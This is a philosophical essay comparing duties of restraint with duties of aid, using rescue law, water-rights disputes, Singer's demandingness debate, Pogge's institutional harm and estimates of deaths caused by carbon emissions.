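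Galvin's strongest argument compares beneficence to a debt of five dollars. The debtor may choose to pay in cash or by cheque, but he must pay the full amount. If beneficence also left people free to choose only the means, it would be as strict as the debt, and Kant's distinction would disappear. Galvin still thinks people can do too little, and doubts that Elon Musk would count as acting beneficently if he sent Oxfam a cheque for five dollars.

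The rigorist reading makes the duty more definite, because one must help whenever one can unless another duty prevents it. It also makes the duty far more demanding. In a rich country one can nearly always do something for somebody, so such duties would, as Galvin puts it, be "looming over us in every waking moment".

### Who has to provide

Onora O'Neill objects that welfare rights do not specify who must provide the help. Everyone can refrain from assaulting everyone else, but nobody can feed everyone. If "ought" implies "can", no one has a duty to feed every hungry person, so a hungry woman cannot identify anyone who owes her a meal until an institution such as a welfare office assigns the work. O'Neill still holds that people have a duty to help, but they do not owe that help to this woman in particular.

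The same problem affects the further duties of protection that Waldron attached to rights against harm. Collins observes that no single agent has the resources to protect everyone, so it is as unclear who must protect a woman from assault as who must feed her.

Some philosophers reply that the dominant institution in each society has the duty, a position suggested by Thomas Pogge's view that human rights are claims on coercive institutions. Collins answers with the example of health care in Gaza. Hamas governed the territory, but Egypt and Israel affected which medical supplies could cross its borders, so perhaps no single body could guarantee adequate care. Martha Nussbaum and Bill Wringe have defended different versions of another reply, that humanity as a whole is responsible. Collins objects that humanity has no way of making decisions, and that blaming it would be unfair to people who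 had done their share or more while others did nothing.

Amartya Sen suggested that everyone owes each person "reasonable consideration" of what they could do to help. Collins thinks this is too loose and tries to make it exact. For each basic good, such as education, an agent should:

1. List the measures she reasonably believes would bring someone closer to having it.
2. Discard any that she does not reasonably believe to be permissible.
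3. Keep those with the highest expected value, counting the cost to herself.
4. Choose at random if several are equally good or she cannot compare them.

Suppose someone could either tutor disadvantaged children, which would leave her no time to write a novel, or pay for deworming treatment, which would use up the money for a painting. If she cannot say which is better overall, she should roll a die. Collins argues that this removes her discretion entirely, because the roll leaves her only one option, which she did not choose.

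The procedure ends in a single act, but the hard questions come up again in the third step, where she has to decide how much her novel is worth compared with the children's education. Two conscientious people could follow every step and give very different amounts. The procedure also changes what people have a right to. Collins accepts that on this view people have rights to fair consideration and to whatever help it leads to, but no right to food itself. If everyone deliberated properly and acted on the result, a person who still starved would have no complaint against anyone.

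Others question what O'Neill's objection shows. Tomalty (2014), in *The force of the claimability objection to the human right to subsistence*, considers two replies, that a right can exist even if nobody can claim it and that the right to subsistence is claimable after all. She finds that neither works on the usual understanding of that right, and proposes a "practical" interpretation instead. Preda, in *Can there be positive human rights*, takes the real worry to be whether positive rights can have matching duties that fall on everyone in the world. Etinson's reply, in *Human Rights, Claimability and the Uses of Abstraction*, is the most useful for comparing the two kinds of duty. He argues that a claimable right needs more than an identified duty-bearer, and that O'Neill's objection therefore applies most naturally to abstract rights rather than to welfare rights as such. If he is right,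 a negative right could also be unclaimable if everyone had a duty to respect it but nobody knew what respecting it involved.

### How the law has dealt with rescue

Courts and legislators have had to decide whether a duty to help can be clear enough to enforce. In England and most of the United States, the common law imposes no general duty to rescue a stranger. In *Buch v. Amory Manufacturing Co.* (1898), the Supreme Court of New Hampshire imagined a man who could safely lift a two-year-old off a railway track but does not. The court thought people might justly call him "a ruthless savage and a moral monster", but held that he would not be liable for the child's injury or death. It reasoned that the law does not enforce purely moral obligations, and did not rely on the duty being unclear.

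Other jurists did worry about clarity. In 1837, while drafting a criminal code for India, the historian and politician Thomas Macaulay considered a surgeon who refuses to travel from Calcutta to Meerut to perform an operation. The surgeon is the only man in India who can do it, and the patient will die without it. Macaulay asked whether the surgeon should count as a murderer. His difficulty was how much the law could require of the surgeon, although it was clear who would have to act and for whom. His draft made people answerable for harmful omissions only where the law already required them to act, as it requires a jailer to feed his prisoners.

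In the English case *Stovin v Wise* (1996), Lord Hoffmann gave several reasons for treating omissions differently from acts. One was that a duty to rescue invades freedom more than a duty to act carefully. Another, which he called the "Why pick on me?" argument, was that a large and indeterminate group of people might be able to help, and the law would need a reason to hold one of them liable rather than another. In 1973, the American legal scholar Richard Epstein had questioned where a duty to help would stop. If the law can make someone throw a rope because doing so is almost no burden to him, Epstein asked, why can't it make him give ten dollars to a charity that would save a starving child?

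Many countries in continental Europe punish people who fail to make an easy rescue. German law requires people to help in accidents and emergencies when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of them, particularly if they can give it without substantial danger to themselves or neglecting other important duties. The maximum penalty is a year in prison. French law requires people to help someone in peril, either personally or by calling for help, if this poses no risk to themselves or others. The basic offence carries up to five years in prison. Vermont, one of the few American states with a general duty to help, requires people to give "reasonable assistance" to anyone they know is exposed to grave physical harm, unless others are already providing it. The maximum fine is $100.

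These statutes settle the four questions by narrowing the duty. It falls on people who know about an emergency and can help, concerns the person in danger, does not require serious risk, and ends when the emergency does or when somebody else takes over. Often a phone call is enough. The statutes also avoid Epstein's problem by leaving out long-term need, so a German who never gives to famine relief breaks no rescue law. Governments usually deal with hunger through taxes and public agencies, which set exactly how much each taxpayer owes, as O'Neill thought institutions had to do.

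A German case from 2016 shows how such a law answers Lord Hoffmann's question. An 83-year-old man collapsed in the lobby of a bank in Essen, and several customers walked around him to use the cash machines before one called for help. He later died, though medical evidence suggested that earlier help would not have saved him. In 2017 a court fined three of the customers between €2,400 and €3,600. They said they had thought he was a homeless man sleeping. Each customer had the same duty to help until somebody acted, so the law did not have to single one out.

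Prosecutions under the American statutes are rare. In 1981 Vermont's Supreme Court held that its state's statute did not oblige bystanders to break up a fight, because doing so would endanger them. The legal scholar David Hyman found in a 2006 review of American cases that proven refusals to make a safe rescue were extremely rare, while rescues were common even when they were dangerous. Courts may therefore have had few chances to test how clear these duties are. But the statutes' wording seems no vaguer than much of the law against causing harm, which requires drivers to take "reasonable care" and people defending themselves to use "reasonable force".

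### Positive duties that are clear, and negative duties that are not

Galvin counts parental duties as perfect, and the basic ones leave little doubt about who must act or for whom. Even without a rescue statute, a parent knows that she must feed her baby. Parental duties become less definite as the child grows, since no one can say exactly how many piano lessons, for example, a parent owes.

Strangers can have equally definite duties. *Positive Rights* (Alm 2022) describes a drowning man and a woman standing next to a public life preserver. She can certainly save him by throwing it, nobody else can, and there is nobody else for her to save. Alm chose this kind of case partly to avoid O'Neill's objection, because one can identify the person with the duty "unproblematically". It is also clear how much she must do and when she may stop. A second bystander would not make her duty vague, as the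 Essen bank case shows, but a second drowning man might if she had only one life preserver.

Negative duties can also be vague. Kant held that people have a negative duty to do nothing that might tempt others into acts for which their consciences will later torment them, but he admitted that this duty has no definite limits. A host might wonder whether offering a second glass of wine to a guest who drinks too much would breach it, and a novelist could worry about almost any book. They could leave a margin, as one can with assault, but they would have to give up a great deal, because nearly anything might tempt somebody.

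Each of the clear positive duties falls on a person singled out by something such as parenthood, a promise or being the only one there. Most hungry people have no such connection with anyone able to feed them. The examples therefore show that duties to help are not always less definite than duties of restraint, but the contrast between assault and hunger still holds.

### What belongs to whom

A more serious objection is that a duty not to interfere has no content without a baseline, which people cannot set until they have settled who is entitled to what. Steiner's property rights needed such a settlement, and Kant thought a legal duty required determining exactly what is mine and what is yours ("meum and tuum"), with something like mathematical proportion.

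In Colorado in the 1860s, the people behind the Left Hand Ditch Company began diverting water from a creek to irrigate land in another valley. Farmers later settled along the creek below. During the dry summer of 1879, too little water reached them, so they tore out part of the company's dam, and the company sued. Suppose the creek carried 100 units of water a day and the company took 70. If the farmers needed 50, they were 20 units short.

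The farmers relied on the rule used in wetter places, which entitles owners of land along a stream to have its water keep flowing past them. The company relied on a rule that gives the water to whoever uses it first.

| What happens | If landowners along the creek are entitled to its flow | If the first user is entitled to the water |
|---|---|---|
| The company takes 70 units | It interferes with the farmers | It uses what is its own |
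| The company leaves another 20 units in the creek | It stops taking the farmers' water | It helps the farmers |
| The farmers break the dam | They resist an interference | They interfere with the company |

The creek, the dam and the crops are the same in both columns. Both sides could have agreed that nobody should interfere with anyone else and still disagreed about who was interfering. In *Coffin v. Left Hand Ditch Co.* (1882), the Colorado Supreme Court decided for the company, reasoning that the farmers' rule did not suit a dry country where people could not grow crops without irrigation. The court could not have worked out which rule to choose from the word "interference". The same problem arises for anyone who instructs an AI system not to interfere with people.

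Someone who defends the clarity of negative duties can answer that, whichever rule was chosen, everyone in Colorado had a duty to leave other people's water alone, even while nobody was sure whose water it was. This supports O'Neill's point about duty-bearers, but the farmer beside the dam still doesn't know what he must do. His situation fits Etinson's argument that identifying who has a duty is not enough.

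Some entitlements are much less disputed than others. The duty not to assault also depends on a baseline, namely that each person's body belongs to that person, but hardly anyone is unsure whose body is whose. Philosophers such as Woollard disagree about why a body belongs to someone, but people can refrain from assault without settling that question. The duty not to assault is therefore still clearer than a general duty to feed the hungry. The contrast is much weaker for water, land and clean air, where courts and legislatures determine what people must refrain from doing, just as they determine what a taxpayer contributes to famine relief.

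Need is in one respect easier to identify than interference. A doctor can tell that a child is malnourished without knowing who owns the nearest grain store, although anyone who wants to feed the child from that store will need to know. If the Colorado court had chosen the other rule, the burden of restraint would also have shifted to the company, which would have had to let its own fields dry out to leave the farmers alone.

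## What refraining costs and what helping costs

Most duties of restraint require people to give up far less than a season's crops. A commuter can read, sleep or look out of the train window and still fulfil her duty not to kill the passenger next to her.

Jonathan Bennett used the fact that refraining is usually easier than helping to explain why people think doing harm is worse than allowing it. *Morality and Consequences* (Bennett 1980) separated what happens because a person did something from what happens because she didn't, and he later drew that line by counting the ways she could have behaved. She does harm if most of them would have avoided it, in which case avoiding it was probably easy. She allows harm if only a few would have, and avoiding it was probably harder because she had to find one of those few and carry it out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry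 on doing and allowing, Bennett held that contributing to a harm is worse when one could easily have avoided it than when avoiding an equal harm would have been very difficult. On this account, killing is usually worse than letting die, and so people come to believe that it is worse in itself. Bennett thought that neither is worse when the two are equally hard to avoid and nothing else differs.

Because refraining takes no time, sparing a million people also takes no more effort than sparing one. Lichtenberg imagines someone protesting that she has to avoid killing this person, and that person, and everyone else too. The protest is absurd, though it would be reasonable if she had to feed them all.

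### What it costs to save a life

The philosopher Peter Singer made the question of how much people must give up to help others central to ethics. Singer (1972) wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* while nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter. He described a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. The man ought to wade in, although he will muddy his clothes. Singer explained this by the principle that people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance". The principle applies even when the people in need are far away or millions of others could help instead. It therefore implies that someone in London does wrong if she buys fashionable clothes when she could send the money to the refugees, much as the man would if he walked on.

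The man at the pond pays only once. To work out what the principle costs when the need continues, we need to know how much it costs to save a life. Estimates from GiveWell (2021), an American organisation that evaluates charities, range from $3,500 per life for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets. These figures, last updated in November 2025, are averages over grants made from 2022 to 2024. Suppose a woman has $60,000 a year after tax and can save a life for $5,000.

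| Lives she saves in a year | What she gives | What she has left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $55,000 |
| 4 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 8 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| 12 | $60,000 | Nothing |

Malaria alone kills about 600,000 people a year, so she would run out of money long before she ran out of people to save. Singer would let her stop before the last row, but his strong principle requires her to keep giving until another gift would cause her and her dependants as much suffering as it would prevent.

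Prices like these are rough. GiveWell (2017) warns that its estimates depend on limited data and informed guesses, and reports that in 2011 it found errors that had made another organisation's published figure wrong by a factor of about 100. Charities' own figures are often far too low. A net costs only a few dollars, but saving a life costs far more because most children who receive a net would have survived without it. The cost per life also rises as people give more. In one of GiveWell's illustrations, the first $1 million spent on nets goes where malaria is worst and saves 200 lives at $5,000 each, while the next $2 million saves 250 lives at $8,000 each.

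If the price of saving a life fell to $500, the woman could save 80 people instead of eight with her $40,000, but Singer's principle would still require her to give all of it as long as others were dying. She would also still have to find out which charities work, which Lichtenberg counts as part of the burden of helping.

### The demandingness objection

Many philosophers conclude that a principle with these results must be wrong, because people are entitled to keep a good part of their lives for their families, friends and projects. This is the demandingness objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* reports a version in which critics say Singer has erased the line between duty and acts that are admirable but go beyond duty, which philosophers call supererogatory.

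Singer answered in 1972 that people's reluctance to accept his conclusion was not evidence against it, since most people are to some degree self-interested. He later suggested that asking the public for less, such as 10% of income, might be more productive. The woman would then give $6,000 a year, enough to save slightly more than one life. But Singer kept the strong principle, so the lower figure is mainly about what to ask of people and does not settle what they ought to do.

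The objection could mean that there is a fixed limit to how much any duty can demand. York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, argues against such a limit with the example of a village whose inhabitants take turns keeping watch at night. Whoever is on guard must sound a horn if attackers come, although the noise will draw them to her and may get her killed. She has agreed to this, and her neighbours' agreement to do the same keeps her safe on other nights. It seems she must sound the horn, even if attacks come every few nights. York concludes that a sacrifice can be too great only in relation to the reason for making it. For example, a person may refuse to give up her life to provide everyone in the world with a free latte, however much pleasure the lattes would give in total.

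If York is right, the woman cannot justify refusing just by pointing to the $40,000. She has to explain why keeping it matters enough to outweigh eight lives. Singer's principle already requires comparing what she would lose with what others would gain, and she disagrees with him about how much extra weight she may give to her own loss.

Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, argues that critics' charge of excessive demands is little more than an endorsement of the status quo. He thinks the real fault is unfairness, because people who do their part have to do more when others don't. *Give Till It Hurts?* quotes him as writing, "Surely I should only have to do my own fair share." He therefore proposes that what a person must give should not rise when others give less than they ought to.

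By Singer's figures, keeping the refugees alive for a year would have cost about £464 million, which 93 million people could have raised by giving £5 each. If only a tenth of them had given, each would have had to give £50 to raise the same sum. Murphy would still ask each of them for £5. Singer had already considered this reasoning and replied that a person would owe only £5 if everyone else gave £5, but that not everyone would.

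Murphy can accept that the refugees would then get less than they need and still deny that the remaining donors have to make up the difference. This is plausible for a relief fund but much less so at the pond. If two children are drowning and the only other bystander walks away, Murphy's proposal seems to let the man rescue one child and go home. Few people would accept his leaving when rescuing the second child would only make his clothes muddier.

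Ordinary duties of restraint don't raise this problem. When someone else robs an old woman, her neighbour's duty not to rob her becomes no more demanding.

### When restraint is expensive

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on doing and allowing points out that throwing a life preserver can be easier than not killing someone who has treated you appallingly. Refraining from killing that person takes no time or money, but it can take a great deal of self-control.

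In *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, Sobel describes a case in which restraint demands more than aid would. Sally will die without a new kidney. Joe has two healthy ones and could live a decent but reduced life with one. If he refuses to give her a kidney, she may not kidnap him and take it. She loses her life by meeting her duty of restraint, whereas Joe would have lost a kidney by meeting a duty of aid.

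Sally's case also shows a gap in Bennett's explanation. She can avoid kidnapping Joe by doing almost anything else, such as writing letters, going for a walk or watching television, so on Bennett's count this harm is about as easy to avoid as any. But she will die if she does any of these things instead. The number of harmless options gives some idea of how hard it is to carry out a duty, but it doesn't measure what the agent loses by giving up the harmful one.

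Ease also doesn't explain people's judgements when the two kinds of duty cost the same. In an example of Lichtenberg's, most people would agree that Emma has less responsibility to help the homeless if helping would cost her $10,000. But if James will lose $10,000 unless he kills his uncle, nobody thinks this weakens his duty not to kill him. Bennett could reply that people learned to condemn killing from ordinary cases, where it is easy to avoid, and judge James the same way out of habit. That is possible, but people would probably condemn James just as firmly after noticing that the sums were equal.

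Shelly Kagan used the same contrast against Samuel Scheffler, who had proposed letting people give their own interests extra weight. Suppose people may count their own losses and gains ten times over. A man may then refuse to spend $1,000 to save a stranger from losing $5,000, since his $1,000 counts as $10,000. But by the same arithmetic, he may inflict a $5,000 loss on the stranger to gain $1,000. Anyone who wants to allow the refusal but forbid inflicting the loss needs a separate reason, because the man has $1,000 at stake in both cases.

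The burden of complying does limit some duties not to harm. In a 1947 American case, Judge Learned Hand held that someone who fails to take a precaution is liable only if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by its gravity, L. If a boat owner's loose mooring has a 1% chance of causing $50,000 of damage, P × L is $500, so the owner must buy a $300 rope but need not buy an $800 one. Lichtenberg notes that duress and necessity can reduce guilt even for violent crimes, and concludes that burdens should count for both kinds of duty or for neither. They do count for both, but James's case suggests that they count for much less when someone means to kill.

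Restraint can also burden people who do risky things. The boat owner, for example, must either buy the rope or give up the boat.

### Whose costs count

Sobel's main argument concerns the word "demanding". Suppose Joe would lose 10 units of well-being by donating a kidney, and Sally would lose 100 by dying without it. Measured by the size of the loss, allowing Joe to refuse is harder on Sally than requiring him to donate is on Joe, yet philosophers call only the requirement too demanding. Sobel argues that they can do so only if they already think that the losses people suffer by complying with a moral theory matter more than the losses the theory lets happen to people nobody has to help. Consequentialists deny this, so the demandingness objection cannot be the basic reason for rejecting consequentialism.

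A defender of the objection might answer that the problem is how relentless the demands are, and that large required sacrifices might be bearable if people had regular breaks from them, such as weekends. Sobel replies that people who go without help are usually still poor or ill during those breaks.

Another answer is that "demand" refers only to what a theory requires, and therefore to the costs of complying with it. Sobel allows this usage, but says that those who adopt it must then show why a theory that is less demanding in this narrow sense is better if it leaves people worse off overall. In a later article, *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, Sobel argues that the objection can succeed only with an explanation of which costs count as especially demanding. Woollard's argument that people need a protected say over their own bodies and belongings could provide that explanation.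 If it does, Joe may refuse chiefly because the kidney is his, and only secondarily because of how much he would miss it.

Sobel concedes that, as the world is, people who followed consequentialism would bear much higher costs over their lives than people who followed its main rivals. His argument therefore leaves intact the claim that restraint usually costs less than aid. But it undermines the step from "aid would cost me a great deal" to "I don't have to give it", since the same reasoning ought to give some weight to what Sally loses.

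### The cost of protection

In *Basic Rights* (1980), the American philosopher Henry Shue argued that every basic right involves three kinds of duty: to avoid depriving people of something, to protect them from others who would deprive them of it, and to aid those who have been deprived. The right to physical security requires people not to assault one another, but it also requires someone to run a police force and help the victims of assault. The right to subsistence has the same structure. A family that lives off its own bean field doesn't need anyone to feed it as long as nobody takes the field. If somebody tries to take it, the family needs protection, and if the protection fails, it needs food.

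Lichtenberg concludes that negative rights demand more than people have traditionally thought, while positive rights may demand less. Shue's division also shows that the usual comparison is lopsided, because it sets the least demanding duty behind security, not assaulting anyone, against the most demanding duty behind subsistence, feeding the hungry. For most people, leaving the bean field alone is as easy as not assaulting its owners, and a police force is expensive whether it protects the field or the owners.

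The American scholars Stephen Holmes and Cass Sunstein argued in *The Cost of Rights* (1999) that every legal right costs public money, because a right is worth little in law without a remedy, and taxpayers have to pay for the courts and officials that remedies require. A homeowner relies on the police to remove intruders and on public records to prove that she owns the house. Holmes and Sunstein therefore rejected the idea that a government must spend money to provide welfare but can respect property merely by staying away.

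Libertarians can reply that this is the cost of enforcing duties, not of complying with them. If everyone did what they ought to, the police would have almost nothing to do, so most of the expense of protecting negative rights would disappear. Much of the expense of aid would remain, because hungry people would still need food that someone had to grow and pay for.

This is a good reply, but negative rights still have a public cost. The farmers and the ditch company in Colorado both thought they were in the right, so even perfectly conscientious people would sometimes need a court. And in the actual world, a libertarian who wants police needs someone to pay for them. A tax for that purpose requires people to contribute to the protection of others, which is a positive duty that a householder can't fulfil by doing nothing.

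Governments in rich countries nevertheless spend far more on aid than on protection. According to Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, EU governments spent about 19% of GDP on social protection in 2023, about 7% on health, and about 1.7% on public order and safety, which includes police, courts, prisons and fire services. Social protection and health together therefore cost roughly fifteen times as much as public order and safety. They cost nearly nine times as much if defence, at about 1.3%, is also counted as protection.

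These figures are only a loose guide to what the duties cost. About half of social protection spending goes on old age, mostly as pensions, and many pensioners paid contributions towards them for decades. The figures for public order leave out what people spend on locks and private guards. Public spending also reflects what voters are willing to fund. Rich donor countries spent about 0.33% of their national income on official aid to poorer ones in 2024, according to the OECD, but this doesn't show that helping the world's poor requires less money than policing Europe. Holmes and Sunstein are right that negative rights cost public money, but their argument does not show that negative and positive rights cost similar amounts.

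### When restraint costs less than aid

To compare the two costs for a particular agent, let b be the value to her of her best option, r the value of her best option that breaches no duty of restraint, and a the value of her best option that breaches no such duty and also gives the aid she owes. Restraint costs her b − r, and aid costs her a further r − a. Restraint costs less than aid whenever b − r is smaller than r − a.

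For the commuter, b − r is zero, because strangling her neighbour would not make her better off. For Sally, it is the rest of her life. They differ because the commuter already has what she needs, or can get it by asking or paying. If surgeons could give Sally an artificial kidney tomorrow, she would give up almost nothing by refraining, though her duty to Joe would be the same. Most people in rich and peaceful countries give up little by refraining from harm, partly because they can get most of what they want through trade and public services. People who are starving or besieged have to give up more.

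The other difference, r − a, depends on how many people need help, how much one person can do for them and how many others are helping. If fifty healthy neighbours share the care of one sick man, each has to cook for him only once every fifty days. In York's example, someone alone on the moon faces few or no moral demands. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought utilitarianism would not demand much in practice because most people could do little for others. Murphy objected that this depended entirely on circumstances, which have since changed. The woman with $60,000 owes so much under Singer's principle because she can now save a stranger's life on another continent by bank transfer. Greater power to help makes a duty of aid more demanding unless the number of helpers also grows or the need shrinks.

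Aid can therefore be the less demanding duty, as it is for someone who is desperately poor but standing next to a life preserver. For a person with plenty of money in a world with many poor people, restraint will usually be much less demanding than aid, provided that her ordinary way of life harms no one. If driving to work or buying a shirt harms someone, r is lower than she thought, however rich she is.

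## When ordinary life harms other people

Most people find it easy not to kill or rob because they seldom want to, but they do want to drive, heat their homes and buy cheap clothes. Lichtenberg argues that these activities now contribute to serious harms, which she calls the "New Harms", and that it has therefore become difficult not to harm people.

### Shopping, heating and travel

Someone who wanted to stop contributing to these harms would have to fly and drive less, turn down the thermostat and give up factory-farmed meat. She would also have to find out whether eight-year-olds had knotted her rug, and whether the coltan in her phone had helped to pay for a war in Congo. Lichtenberg points out that the burden goes beyond lost comforts. Breaking old habits takes constant attention, and it takes time to research which products do harm and what to buy instead, whereas not robbing a bank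 requires no research.

When one man breaks another's nose, his punch is enough to cause the harm, and he sees the result. With the New Harms, each person adds a little to a harm that thousands or millions of people cause together, usually far away. People feel little guilt about this, much as they feel little guilt about failing to help distant strangers. Buying sugar is an older example. In the 1790s, more than 300,000 of about eight million English people boycotted sugar to try to end the slave trade.

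Lichtenberg partly agrees with the objection that one shopper's restraint changes nothing. She thinks $100 sent to Oxfam is more likely to make a difference than $100 worth of cuts in one's own carbon emissions. If only results mattered, people would have more reason to help strangers than to stop contributing to these harms, which reverses the usual ranking.

But Lichtenberg doesn't think only results matter. The philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. Someone else will take the job if George refuses, yet he seems to have good reason to refuse, because he has a special responsibility for his own actions. Lichtenberg thinks this also applies to buying stolen goods or goods made with exploited labour, since theft and exploitation are wrong however many people take part. Burning petrol is different,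 because it harms people only when many do it. She suggests that each person might keep to a fair share, meaning a level of emissions that would be sustainable if everyone in the country kept to it. That would make restraint more bearable but also less clear, since a driver can't tell how large her share is without knowing a good deal about the climate.

### Harm through institutions

The philosopher Thomas Pogge argued in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that people in rich countries also do harm through the institutions they support. He took human rights to impose only negative duties, and Lichtenberg notes that this was meant to keep his argument "widely acceptable". It let him argue that the rich were violating rights on an enormous scale even by libertarian standards. The governments of rich countries shape and enforce the rules of international trade, lending and patents. Pogge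 argued that these rules foreseeably keep many people in severe poverty, that workable alternatives would not, and that ordinary citizens share responsibility for the rules.

One of his examples is the practice of letting whoever controls a country by force sell its resources and borrow in its name. A general who seizes power can sell oil to pay the soldiers who keep him there, and a later democratic government has to repay his loans. The philosopher Leif Wenar concluded that Western consumers may be buying stolen goods when they buy petrol, cosmetics or laptops.

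Pogge thought people could avoid wrongdoing without withdrawing from society, by making reasonable efforts to protect the victims and reform the rules. These efforts take time and money, so nobody can fulfill this negative duty by doing nothing.

Critics doubt that the rules harm the poor. Mathias Risse pointed out that people in poor countries have become healthier and better educated under the present order. Pogge, however, compared the present order with a just and feasible one, not with the past. That comparison is reasonable, since a slave-owner who feeds his slaves a little better every year still harms them. But the accusation of harm then depends on what the rich owe the poor, and a libertarian who thinks they owe only non-interference will reject the comparison. Alan Patten objected that Pogge's just order would have to make up for bad government within poor countries, and that asking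 the rich to provide it amounts to asking them to help.

Critics also observe that South Korea grew rich under much the same global rules as countries that stayed poor, which suggests that domestic policy matters more than those rules. Pogge answered that pupils in the same class also get different marks, and that this doesn't show their teacher is good. Even so, it is hard to say how much of any country's poverty is due to an individual American voter. Lichtenberg sees a similar difficulty with colonialism, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

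Pogge's argument works best for the resource trade, where buyers do harm by paying a thief. It works less well when the complaint is that rich countries have failed to adopt better rules.

Elizabeth Ashford's *The Alleged Dichotomy Between Positive and Negative Rights and Duties* (2009) challenges the division that both Pogge and his critics rely on. Chronic poverty usually has many causes, and often no single firm or government could end it. Suppose a garment worker has to accept a dangerous job because foreign buyers push prices down and her government does not enforce its safety laws. Only a joint reform by the buyers and the government would protect her. One could describe their duty to carry it out as a duty to stop harming her or as a duty to protect her, but the work would be the same, so calling the buyers' duty negative would not make it easier to fulfil. The distinction still applies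 to some individual acts, since a manager who locks the fire exit does something that a buyer who never inspects the factory does not.

### One person's carbon emissions

Climate change is a New Harm that can be roughly quantified. In *The mortality cost of carbon*, Bressler (2021) gave a central estimate of 0.000226 deaths by 2100 for each extra tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes. He added estimates of how temperature affects death rates to an established model of the economy and the climate, then compared deaths with and without the extra tonne. Multiplying the deaths per tonne by a person's lifetime emissions gives the expected number of deaths those emissions cause.

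| Average person in | Lifetime emissions (tonnes) | Expected deaths if the world warms by 4.1°C by 2100 | Expected deaths if it warms by 2.4°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,276 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| The world | 347 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| India | 127 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Nigeria | 30 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

State of the Planet explains that the American figure is the effect of adding a whole lifetime's emissions in 2020, not a prediction that each living American will kill 0.29 people. The figure is also based on the country's total emissions divided by its population, so it includes emissions from steelworks and power stations that no individual can switch off.

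The uncertainty is large. For the average American, Bressler's range in the hotter scenario runs from about −0.22 to 0.87 deaths, where a negative number would mean that extra warming prevents more deaths than it causes. Carbon Independent's *Mortality and other costs of climate change* reports another estimate of one death per 3,700 tonnes, which would give 0.34 deaths for the average American. Bressler counted only deaths from temperature, so he left out others, such as those from wildfire smoke. *Valuing Wildfire Smoke Related Mortality Benefits from Climate Mitigation* estimates that 3°C of future warming would lead to 46,200 smoke deaths a year in the United States alone.

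According to ProPublica, later work by Bressler suggests that at most 1% of the temperature-related deaths that additional emissions cause will occur in the United States. An American who drives to work therefore can't say that she and other American drivers are mainly endangering one another with their emissions.

Every additional tonne of emissions adds to warming, even if she thinks her own are too small to matter. Abram, Maher and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Quantifying the regional to global climate impacts of individual fossil fuel projects* and apply it to Woodside's Scarborough gas project off Western Australia. The project would cause 484 additional heat-related deaths in Europe this century, according to UNSW's *For the first time, we linked a new fossil fuel project* (2025). Nobody could trace a death to one commuter's share of warming. But on these estimates, the lifetime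 emissions of about three and a half Americans cause one death in the hotter scenario, and it would be strange if none of those people had contributed to it.

### Whether offsetting counts as not harming

Instead of cutting her emissions, the commuter could offset them by paying someone to remove the same amount of carbon dioxide from the air or to emit that much less. The philosopher John Broome argued in *Climate Matters* (2012) that a person who offsets all her emissions does no harm through them, because she adds nothing to the total amount in the air.

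Whether this is right depends on what the offset does. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, compares two cases. Anna releases more toxic waste into a river but immediately filters out an equal amount, so nobody downstream is in more danger than before. Clara raises some people's risk of a road accident and compensates by lowering other people's risk of having to work in exploitative conditions. Unruh argues that Anna avoids doing harm, whereas Clara harms some people and benefits others. The duty not to harm is owed to each possible victim, so Clara cannot fulfil it by helping somebody else.

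A commuter who immediately removed the carbon dioxide from the air would be in Anna's position. Planting trees is less satisfactory, because they take decades to absorb the gas, and the warming in the meantime may kill people. Paying a factory to emit less can work if the factory would otherwise have emitted the gas, because the danger from a tonne of carbon dioxide depends on how much is in the air altogether. This differs from committing a burglary and paying another burglar to stay at home, because each burglary has its own victim.

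The difference between Anna and Clara can be expensive. If removing a tonne costs $200, removing 1,276 tonnes would cost $255,200. At $5,000 a life, the commuter could save 0.29 lives on average by giving $1,450 to a malaria charity. A consequentialist who looked only at deaths would tell her to give the charity that money and any more she had to spend. But if she has a strict duty not to harm, the donation doesn't discharge it. She has to pay for the removal, so restraint costs her about 176 times as much as aid that would prevent the same expected number of deaths.

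### How much risk a duty of restraint allows

A driver can never be certain that she won't kill anyone. According to figures in *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019), the average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in 1,000 accidents involve a death. The average motorist therefore has roughly a 1% lifetime chance of being in a fatal accident.

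The duty not to kill has to permit some risk of death, up to a threshold. If it forbade imposing any risk, it would forbid driving, and even cooking for guests, who might get food poisoning. If it forbade only killings that happen, a man who pointed a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping stranger and pulled the trigger would do nothing wrong as long as the gun didn't go off.

Nozick saw this difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He considered saying that an act violates someone's rights when the probability of a harm multiplied by its size reaches a certain level. The obvious level is the size of the smallest harm that would violate a person's rights if it were certain to happen. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. If we value a life at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a man has an expected cost of one cent.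 A driver probably imposes a greater risk than that whenever somebody crosses the road in front of her. Nozick found it hard to imagine how the tradition could set the level in a principled way.

He turned instead to compensation. Society could forbid a man with epilepsy to drive, for example, if it made up for the disadvantage, perhaps by helping with the cost of taxis. Nozick thought that forbidding all pollution would rule out too much, so he suggested permitting polluting activities whose benefits exceed their costs, with payments to the people they harm. This is sensible policy, but it requires weighing one person's loss against another's gain, which his side-constraints were supposed to prevent.

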